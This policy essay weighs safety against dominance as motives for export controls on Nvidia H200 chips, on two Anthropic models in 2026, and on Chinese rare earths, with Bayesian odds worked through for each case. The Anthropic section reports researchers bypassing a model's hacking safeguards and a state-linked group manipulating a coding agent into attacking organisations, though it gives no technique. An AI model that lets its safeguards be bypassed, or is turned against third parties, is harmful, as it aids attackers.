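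The laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, although they are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware explains that each H200 therefore goes to the United States for inspection, where the government collects a 25% duty, and then to China. If Nvidia sent an identical chip straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, the application would still face a presumption of denial. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably have run the same tests, so the duty is the best explanation for the detour.

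The Bureau also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. ByteDance might therefore find it easier to get a license for an H200 in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, where American officials would have a better chance of checking how it was used. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for this. The Bureau may simply have limited the change to what Trump had announced, which was sales to customers in China.

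### A limit that depends on the American lead

The Bureau said the conditions were meant to ensure that the destination country's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in a way that would harm national security. This threshold is relative, so if American computing power doubled, China's could double too without crossing it.

Taken literally, the January 2026 sentence would be satisfied if China drew level with the United States. That is a weaker goal than earlier ones. In 2022 Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and the quotas of January 2025 would have kept approved data centers abroad about a year behind.

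But the sentence only describes a purpose, and none of the conditions measures China's total computing power, which includes chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. The 50% cap comes closest to a working limit. It counts all sales of a given product since its launch, so if American users had bought 1.2 million H200s, China could have 600,000. American companies would also have all the Blackwell chips, so the real gap would be much larger than two to one. The cap is also relative to American purchases, but the computing power a supercomputer needs to design missiles does not rise when an American company buys more H200s.

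The performance limit has also risen as American chips have improved, as a relative threshold would. The 2022 limit of 4,800 was about 30% of the best American chip's score at the time. The new ceiling of 21,000 is about 58% of the best score in late 2024, and a smaller share of the best score in 2026. Once American chips were far enough ahead, the government allowed sales of a chip that scored more than three times the old limit, which had stayed fixed for three years and had looked like a possible sign of a safety motive.

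In April 2025, the government cited the danger of supercomputers that help to design nuclear weapons. Such a supercomputer is dangerous even if the United States has a bigger one, so a defender would have difficulty arguing that the danger is relative, as Japan said of American cruisers in 1930.

### Selling chips to keep a rival dependent

The loosening is not strong evidence against a dominance motive, because some officials and executives think the United States will stay ahead by selling China chips rather than denying them. If Chinese developers build their software for American chips, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the money they need to improve. China also remains dependent on a supplier that the United States controls.

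Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips. When the Bureau released the January rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said more cautiously that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei.

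In the three-measure model, this theory can change whether a state blocks the chips. Suppose officials decide that a ban on the rival mainly helps Huawei, so that the ban's advantage falls from 8 to −2 while its safety gain stays at 6 and its cost at 4. The state previously blocked the chips whatever its motives, but now it does so only if 6w − 2(1 − w) > 4, which means that safety must have more than three quarters of the weight. A state that cares only about dominance now sells the chips because it has changed its view of how to achieve dominance, not its goal.

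Many of the critics also want dominance. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes them as China hawks who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead. They argue that selling the chips helps China immediately, while any dependence comes later and lasts only until China can make good enough chips of its own.

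China's behavior in 2026 supports the critics. In its report on the Hong Kong stockpile, AsiaOne said that Chinese officials wanted companies to use a limited number of H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running the finished models. That policy gives China American chips for the work where it needs them most and saves much of the remaining market for its own manufacturers. The Chinese government seems to have taken the dependence theory seriously and acted to limit its dependence.

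Chinese companies have been less careful. According to the same report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export controls, worth over $35 billion at list price. So American suppliers can keep a large share of Chinese business, possibly without selling the H200.

The January rule does not fit the dependence theory very well either. A company that wants to make customers dependent usually sells them as much as it can, cheaply. The US government instead capped the volume, put American customers first and added a 25% duty. The rule looks more like a compromise between officials who wanted to allow sales and officials who wanted to block them, with some real safeguards against military use.

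### Other reasons to allow the sales

*Revenue* explains the form of the arrangement better than the decision to sell. The government's 25% share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales is $600 million, or about what the federal government collects in an hour. Even if the H20 had sold as well as Nvidia hoped, a 15% share would have raised at most $750 million a quarter. These sums are too small to drive a decision about national security, although a president might see political value in announcing them. China also did not pay the duty, since Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of it on to its customers.

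*Trade bargaining* fits the timing. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late October 2025 and announced the H200 decision less than six weeks later. AsiaOne's report on the halt calls the result a licensing agreement negotiated by the two governments. But China mostly refused the chips, and governments don't usually refuse what they bargained for. China might have wanted the restriction lifted on principle, hoped for Blackwell chips, or wanted the option to buy H200s if its own chips disappointed. Still, it is unclear what the United States received for the H200 in particular.

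*Lobbying* probably mattered more. Huang spent months pressing for the change, and he had a great deal of money at stake. In a response to the January rule quoted in The Republic, Nvidia praised Trump for letting the American chip industry compete and support well-paid jobs. But Huang also needed an argument that officials could accept, and he chose American leadership. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. In Yandle's terms, Huang was the bootlegger, with a financial interest in the policy, and he gave the Baptists a principled argument for it. Lobbying therefore doesn't exclude a dominance motive, and may have worked by appealing to one.

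In August 2025, Nvidia repeated its request to sell China a modified Blackwell chip, but the government had still not approved one when the January rule came out. This suggests that lobbying was not the whole explanation, since the government left out the most profitable product. It was still either protecting a lead or worried about what the newest chips could do. After Huang left, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes" in its market.

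*A revised view of the danger* is the explanation most consistent with a safety motive. One unnamed person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg Government that Trump had concluded that selling the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. If China can get the same computing power at home, refusing to sell it American chips prevents very little.

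Huawei's products may not have been such a close substitute. A system can match a better one by using more chips, but this doesn't help if chips are scarce. AsiaOne's November 2026 report on the stockpile said that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities, and that the price of a server with eight H200s on China's unofficial market had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei sold enough equally good products. The January rule also doesn't mention Huawei.

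Even if Trump was right about Huawei, this would not show that he cared about safety, because a ban that fails to keep computing power from China protects neither safety nor the American lead. In the model, suppose Huawei's progress reduces the safety gain from blocking chips to 2 and the advantage to 3. Neither exceeds the cost of 4, so every state lifts the ban, whatever its motives.

The loosening is therefore moderate evidence against safety as the main motive for the restrictions. Suppose that without bargaining, lobbying and Huawei's progress, 15% of safety-minded governments and 40% of dominance-minded ones would still have allowed the sales. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the odds of safety to dominance would then be 3:8. But those pressures could affect either kind of government. If they add 20 percentage points to both figures, the odds become 7:12, or a 37%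 chance that safety was the main motive.

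## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

Five months after easing H200 chip sales to China, the US government barred all foreigners, including Canadians as well as Chinese, from using two new Anthropic AI models. It lifted the order 18 days later.

Officials named a flaw, Anthropic fixed it and the order ended, all within a month. The case therefore shows how a restriction can change after a company addresses the danger that officials cite. But Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the government, so retaliation is a possible motive alongside safety and dominance.

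### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked what looked like requests for help with hacking.

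Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government may have asked Amazon for its views. Officials then had several tense calls with Dario Amodei.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before providing the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). This covered foreign citizens working in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

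Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies.

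Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards. The government withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they acted reluctantly when he refused. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another said the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust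 (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Some outsiders agreed. A commentary in Lawfare praised Anthropic's precautions but said the company "blew them off" when officials raised Jassy's concerns.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

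On June 30 Anthropic added that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the government to lift the order, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

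The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the models (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Both accounts of the danger could be mostly true. Anthropic was describing what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while officials were worried about what a more determined attacker might obtain the same way.

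That worry had some basis. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organizations in 2025. It also describes a July 2026 test by Britain and the US of Kimi K3, a newer model than K2.7. Kimi K3 did not gain the most serious kind of control over the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did in about 20. Chinese intelligence would therefore have gained something from full access to a leading American model. But Anthropic says that Amazon's technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and no public evidence contradicts this.

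In judging officials' motive, what they believed matters more than who was right. An official who mistook a minor flaw for a grave one would still have acted out of concern for safety.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company it needs a license because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

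Using these powers to control access to a running model was new. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau had said that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the law. The abandoned 2025 controls on model weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

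Stretching the law is weak evidence of motive, because an official in a hurry will use whatever power is available. But the choice of law affected the order's terms. Export controls apply to foreigners, and the testing of new models under President Trump's June 2 executive order was voluntary, so the government may have had no quick way to make Anthropic withdraw a model from Americans.

### Who lost access

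Lutnick said he feared that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But his order covered every ally, even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. The Biden administration's chip quotas, by contrast, had favored 18 countries. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

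Fear of diversion explains part of this. People may be able to pass on access to a model just by sharing a password, without the shipment that smuggling a chip requires. Semafor reported that US officials thought some partners with access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China. Officials who had just decided that the danger was urgent might also have preferred to start with a total ban and make exceptions later.

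A dominance motive does not explain the ban on allies much better. The order locked out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed them to fix the flaw. The shutdown also left American businesses without a leading American model for 18 days.

The order's wording let Americans keep using the models. Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable altogether, and a source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic got 90 minutes to pull the model. If these accounts are right, the government was willing to take Fable away from Americans too, and the exemption for Americans, which looks like a sign of dominance, probably came from the law the government used.

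The partial exemption of June 26 is better evidence of a wish to keep Americans ahead. American organizations got Mythos 5 back while Anthropic's foreign partners waited, although a bank in London needs to find its own security flaws as much as one in New York does. The safety explanation is that the government can vet and supervise American organizations more easily. Lutnick did let those organizations' foreign employees use the model, so by then he cared more about people's employers than their nationality.

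### Why other models stayed online

If weaker models could produce the same results, a government that feared those results should have restricted those models too. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to do so. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability. Any future model that did would have to go through the government before release, so the threshold is absolute.

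The official's answer is reasonable if the danger was the ability that Fable's safeguards restricted, an ability other public models lacked. But if the danger was the particular results in Amazon's report, the answer fails, because GPT-5.5 would have been just as dangerous as Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, which suggests that officials were thinking of the underlying ability, since an order aimed only at the flaw that let Amazon bypass Fable's safeguards could have excluded Mythos.

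OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 soon tested whether the policy applied to other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the June 26 release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limit a "short-term step". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), OpenAI had described the government's reviews as unsustainable.

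In the three-measure model, a government's limits on its own firms are a sign of a safety motive. The limit on GPT-5.6 was mild, since OpenAI expected it to last only weeks. Even so, a government that cared only about its lead in AI would probably not have held back the newest models of two leading American companies in the same month.

OpenAI received a request, while Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties". This difference in treatment may reflect ill will toward Anthropic or, if the officials' account is accurate, the company's refusal to cooperate.

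### Why the order ended

The day after the order, Sacks said that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). He said this before anyone knew how the dispute would end, so his statement is more informative than an explanation given afterwards. Anthropic then built the new classifier, government researchers tested it, and the order ended, which is what we would expect if the motive was safety. By contrast, when the government loosened its controls on chips for China, nothing public suggested that the danger it had cited had shrunk.

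A state that wanted to keep foreigners behind would also have had an easy excuse to keep the order in place, because Anthropic had said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that someone was likely to find a universal bypass eventually.

Statements about the order give reason for caution, however. On June 12 an official gave Axios a different condition for ending the order, saying the government first had to harden its own national security systems. When the order ended, Lutnick and Anthropic both spoke of their work on Fable 5 instead.

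Anthropic also says that the Center's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the fix may have reduced the danger only slightly, and officials may have welcomed an excuse to end an order that was upsetting allies and American companies.

Besides a fix, the government got Anthropic's promise of expanded early access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. These are sensible safety measures, but they also gave the government more influence over future releases. A government that mainly wanted influence might therefore have lifted the order at the same point.

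### Retaliation as a third explanation

In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The company refused because it objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was fighting the designation in court when the June order arrived.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein writes that, if Anthropic's account of the facts is accurate, the order looks like an overreaction at best and part of a "vindictive campaign" at worst. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the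 order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

A possible third motive, retaliation, is a serious problem for any test designed to separate safety from dominance. Evidence against dominance would have to favor safety if those were the only two possible motives, but it may favor retaliation instead.

The order's effect on American exports is an example. In July 2025 President Trump created a program to sell American AI abroad. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* said foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American products. Suppose the chance that a government would issue an order this harmful to its own exports is 30% if it mainly wanted safety, 10% if it wanted dominance, and 50% if it wanted to punish Anthropic. The table adds two more observations, and each probability is conditional on the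 earlier ones. All the candidate motives start equally likely.

| Observation | Probability under safety / dominance / retaliation | Chance of safety with two candidates | Chance of safety with three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | 50% | 33% |
| The order harms American AI exports | 30% / 10% / 50% | 75% | 33% |
| It ends after a tested fix | 80% / 40% / 40% | 86% | 50% |
| OpenAI also has to limit a launch | 50% / 25% / 20% | 92% | 71% |

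If dominance is the only alternative considered, the harm to exports raises the probability that the motive was safety from 50% to 75%. If retaliation is also considered, that probability doesn't change, because the harm is even more likely under retaliation than under safety. After all the evidence is counted, an observer who left out retaliation would be 92% sure that the motive was safety, when the evidence justifies only 71%.

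The result also depends on the starting probability of retaliation, and one in three is probably too high. An observer who gave it 10%, and split the rest equally between safety and dominance, would finish at 86%.

The treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence against retaliation, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, not OpenAI. The government might have restricted both companies to hide a grudge against Anthropic, but that would have been a drastic way to hide it. None of the commitments Anthropic announced on June 30 concerned autonomous weapons or surveillance, so if the order was meant to force concessions on those subjects, it ended without any visible ones.

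Hostility may explain how the order was issued better than why it was issued. Officials who feared a cyberattack might have given a company they liked a weekend rather than 90 minutes to fix the flaw. But ordinary distrust would have had much the same effect. After months of conflict, officials had less reason to believe Amodei when he told them the flaw was narrow, even if they had no wish to punish him.

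### The effect of secrecy

The government did not publish the order. At first the public knew its terms from Anthropic and its reasons from Anthropic and unnamed officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written without the text, correctly identified the statute but discussed a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, whereas the order was based partly on the risk of diversion to military intelligence. Until outsiders knew about that concern, they could not ask why a risk involving a few countries had led to a worldwide ban.

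The letter soon leaked. Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) links to a copy that Bloomberg published the next day. But the leak did not reveal the evidence behind the order. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter with it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this account came from a single source.

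Relying on secondhand reports can make good evidence much weaker. Suppose that a government motivated by safety has an 80% chance of writing an order whose terms fit its stated reasons, and one motivated by dominance has a 20% chance. Someone who reads the order and finds a good fit can multiply the odds that the motive was safety by four. Someone who relies on press reports that are right three times out of four has a 65% chance of hearing about a good fit if the motive was safety and a 35% chance if it was dominance, so hearing about one less than doubles the odds.

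The secrecy is weak evidence of motive, because the Bureau routinely keeps such letters private, including those it has used to restrict chip sales to China. There was also a good safety reason to withhold technical details, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers. That reason does not apply to the order's general purpose or the conditions for lifting it. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, what would resolve it and whether other models had the same weakness. If the government was sincere about safety, it had much to gain from publishing that guidance.

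### How allies and foreign customers saw it

The leaders of the G7 met in Evian, France, days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the unequal access. He called the order the start of an era in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its traditional allies.

Most of the European politicians who reacted were more concerned about dependence than about American motives. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to Geert Wilders of the Dutch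 far right called for Europe to have its own AI.

This reaction makes sense even if the order was entirely about safety, because a British hospital loses the model either way. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Proof of good intentions would therefore have only partly reassured allies. They also needed to know when they might lose access again, and the US government had published no criteria.

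Foreign businesses drew similar conclusions. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies* that the order affected software that banks and law firms used. CEPA, a policy institute, observed that European and Asian customers were looking for "less erratic" suppliers, and that open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. Many of those models are Chinese, so the order may have helped China, whose intelligence services it was meant to hinder.

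American critics contrasted the order with the chip sales. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that banning Fable while selling China the chips to develop its own version was "a gift to China" (Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*). Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, made the same comparison and called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*).

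Both policies are hard to explain by a single motive. An official who feared Chinese hacking would worry about chips that could train a Chinese model with no American safeguards, and one who wanted the world to depend on American technology would not have cut off paying customers in friendly countries. Different officials probably prevailed in the two decisions, as is common in a coalition with mixed motives.

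### What officials said afterwards

When the government began to relax the order, its officials talked about American leadership in AI. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said on June 26 that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Lutnick wrote on June 30 that the work on Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

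Both men were explaining why access was returning, so their remarks are better evidence that the wish to lead helped end the order than that it caused it. Critics could still quote them as admissions of a dominance motive. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes government control over model releases as part of an American bid for technological dominance, but also accepts that suspicion of Chinese attacks on critical infrastructure was at least part of the reason.

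Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave a purely defensive explanation in July. He told the South China Morning Post that the government did not want cyberattacks on "our critical infrastructure or the critical infrastructure of our allies" (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). But Helberg also cares who leads in AI, since he runs Pax Silica, an American initiative to exclude China from AI supply chains. And allies had been complaining for weeks, which would have given any official a reason to mention their safety. Under the order, allies fared worse than American organizations. Anthropic's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they were meant to use to find flaws in their own systems, and the government restored access to American organizations first.

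## Chinese export restrictions: rare earths and AI technology

Outsiders had to rely on leaks and official statements to learn why the US government restricted Anthropic's models. By contrast, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled in 2014 on whether China's limits on rare earth exports served the environmental purposes China gave for them, it could question the Chinese government and count a poor answer against it. China has since drafted export controls on AI. The same method works on those, although the WTO is unlikely ever to apply it to them.

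### The rare earths dispute

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics, wind turbines and the batteries of hybrid cars. EUbusiness reported in *China says rare earths export quota scrapped after WTO ruling* that China had 90% of the world market but only 23% of the reserves. China taxed rare earth exports and set a yearly quota on them. The quota fell from 50,145 tonnes in 2009 to 30,611 in 2014, according to *China lifts rare earths export quota, but grip still remains*. A sharp cut in 2010 made world prices soar.

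The United States complained to the WTO in March 2012 (case DS431), and the European Union and Japan brought parallel complaints. They argued that the system let Chinese manufacturers buy raw materials more cheaply than their foreign competitors could. China replied that mining rare earths damages health and the environment, and that it was conserving a limited resource.

China did not deny that its quotas broke the WTO's general ban on export quotas. It relied on two exceptions in Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. It defended the duties as necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and the quotas under an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which applies only if the state also restricts production or consumption at home. A state that claims an exception must prove it qualifies.

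### Judging purpose by design

A WTO panel heard the case first, and the Appellate Body then heard appeals on points of law. Both examined whether the measures were designed to serve the purposes China gave for them, and neither tried to find out what Chinese officials privately wanted.

In *China – Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten, and Molybdenum* (2014), the WTO's Appellate Body called this examining a measure's "design and structure". The measure must have "a close and genuine relationship of ends and means" with its stated goal. Judges should consider how a government describes its measure, but they need not accept that description. They may also look at the measure's effects, but they don't have to, because effects can take years to appear and their causes are hard to establish, whereas the design can be inspected from the start. Judges should also consider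 the market, since the significance of a quota depends on how much of the metal foreigners buy.

The judges compare the actual measure with an imagined one drafted purely for conservation. This is close to asking which details of a restriction only one motive can explain.

The conservation exception also sets a legal condition on how a government treats its own firms, which is the most informative part of the scope test. The panel had written that the burden of conservation must fall evenly on foreign and domestic users. The Appellate Body found this too strict. It said that domestic limits need not impose an equal burden, but they must be "real" rather than merely "on the books", and they must reinforce the export limits. It added that a measure much harsher on foreigners would still be unlikely to qualify for the exception.

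### The export duties

When China joined the WTO, it promised not to impose most export duties. The WTO panel held, with one member dissenting, that the health exception did not cover this promise, so the duties broke WTO rules whatever their purpose. But the panel's report, published under the same title in March 2014, also examines China's defence in case the exception did apply.

The panel accepted that the harm was grave. Processing rare earths leaves ponds of toxic and radioactive waste that can leak into groundwater, and milling ore from the world's largest rare earth mine, at Bayan Obo, released about 62 tonnes of radioactive dust a year. But China could not connect this harm to the export duties, because only foreign customers paid them and mining for Chinese customers pollutes just as much.

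The complainants submitted an analysis in which the economist Gene Grossman explained why taxing only exports is a poor way to cut pollution. The tax raises the price abroad but lowers it at home, so domestic buyers use more and offset the fall in foreign demand. The panel asked China why it had no matching tax on domestic sales. China answered that the duties reduced foreign consumption, which did not address the question.

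The documents did not support China's environmental defence either. The laws imposing the duties named no environmental aim. Finance ministry announcements called the taxed products "high-polluting", but that label does not explain how taxing exports would make them cleaner. China's cabinet, the State Council, had said that the duties supported exports of "deeply processed products with high technology content". Most finished goods containing the metals were duty-free, which fits that aim. The complainants also pointed out that China could tax mining or pollution directly. China replied that it already did, but the panel saw no reason why it could not raise those taxes.

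### The export quotas

The quotas had a better defence, because China did limit mining and production at home. The panel even accepted that China had a comprehensive conservation programme. It still found that the export quotas were not part of it, for several reasons:

- **Small share.** In 2012 China exported about 14,000 tonnes of processed rare earths out of 82,000 produced. Even a total export ban, with nothing diverted to Chinese buyers, would have saved only 17%.
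- **No limit on Chinese buyers.** The caps on mining and production affected everyone, but the quota affected only foreigners. Exporters could also sell what they did not export to Chinese customers.
- **Timing.** China had export quotas by 2002 but no cap on mining until 2006 and none on production until 2007. It is hard to believe that the quotas existed to enforce caps that came years later.
- **Coverage.** The quotas covered rare earth metals and some alloys that the production cap left out. The panel called this "industrial policy, not conservation".
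- **Finished goods.** China refunded value-added tax on exports of products such as rare earth magnets. A conserved metal could therefore leave the country freely, with a tax refund, once a Chinese factory had made it into a magnet.

The domestic caps may not have restricted anyone. China gave the panel too little evidence of expected demand in 2012 to show that the caps were below that demand.

China argued that a quota is a signal to foreign buyers to look for other sources. The panel agreed that it might be, but thought that the same quota was also a signal to Chinese buyers that their supply was safe, which encouraged them to use more. China also pointed out that exporters had not used up the quotas of 2011 and 2012, so foreigners could have bought more. The panel replied that a decade of restrictions might have driven foreign factories to move to China, and that smugglers were meeting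 some of the remaining demand. This reply is weaker than the rest of the panel's reasoning, because the panel admitted that it could not separate these effects from those of the financial crisis. China lost the point mainly because it had the burden of proof.

In August 2014 the Appellate Body upheld the conclusion on quotas. China agreed to comply by May 2, 2015, according to *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a case history by the Office of the US Trade Representative.

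### What China did next

China ended the quotas on January 1, 2015, and the duties on May 1. It also switched to a price-based tax on mining these metals, which applies no matter who buys them. The complainants had suggested a similar measure.

Dropping the export quotas was a limited change. *China eases export restrictions of rare earth metals* (2015), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, predicted little effect on prices because exports were already below the quotas. IndustryWeek's *China scraps rare earths export quota after WTO ruling* (2015) reports that exporters still needed licenses, and that the United States worried these could become quotas in practice. China was also merging its producers into six large firms, which would make the industry easier to control without a quota.

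### What the ruling left open

The panel found that the quotas and duties were poorly designed for the purposes China claimed, but it did not find that Chinese officials were lying about those purposes. It acknowledged that states have a right to pursue industrial policies and that not every aspect of a quota has to be about conservation. An official could have cared about river pollution and also wanted magnet factories, and the panel did not have to decide how much each concern mattered.

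The burden of proof is another reason for caution. China had to prove its case, so it would have lost even if the evidence had pointed equally to conservation and industrial policy as its motive. Someone who knows only that a state lost should therefore conclude less about its motives than someone who has read the reasons for the ruling.

The evidence that China mainly wanted to help its manufacturers is strong. If unlimited domestic consumption would be allowed by 10% of governments that mainly wanted to conserve a metal and 60% of those that mainly wanted to help their manufacturers, that detail alone shifts even odds to 6:1 in favor of helping manufacturers. The other findings strengthen the case, but they are not independent, since cheap metal for domestic buyers and freely exported magnets may both result from one decision to favor Chinese factories.

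### Why AI restrictions rarely get such a ruling

A government that restricts AI chips or models usually says it is protecting national security, which has its own exception in the GATT. Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods that supply a military establishment. The state does not have to restrict anything at home to use this exception.

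The United States has long argued that each state is the only judge of its own security. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Russia had blocked or rerouted much of the Ukrainian freight crossing its territory to Central Asia. The panel held that it had the power to decide whether there was an emergency. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, but only in good faith. A state therefore cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as security. It also must explain more clearly what it is protecting when the emergency is further from armed conflict.

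The good-faith requirement also applies to the link between the measure and the interest, but the panel asked only that the measure not be implausible as a way to protect that interest. Russia won easily because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

An observer would learn very little about the motives behind AI restrictions by applying that standard. Keeping advanced chips from a rival's army plausibly makes a state safer, whether or not its officials care more about staying ahead. Suppose 95% of chip bans motivated by safety and 85% of those motivated by dominance would meet the standard. Learning that a ban met it would then barely change the odds that the motive was safety. The standard can rule out only crude pretexts, such as a tariff on an ally's furniture justified on security grounds.

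China filed a WTO complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022, two months after the first rules. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for the WTO, and the complaint got no further than consultations, the talks that come before a panel. Winning might have achieved little, because a losing state can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The United States made such an appeal after a panel in another case rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel.

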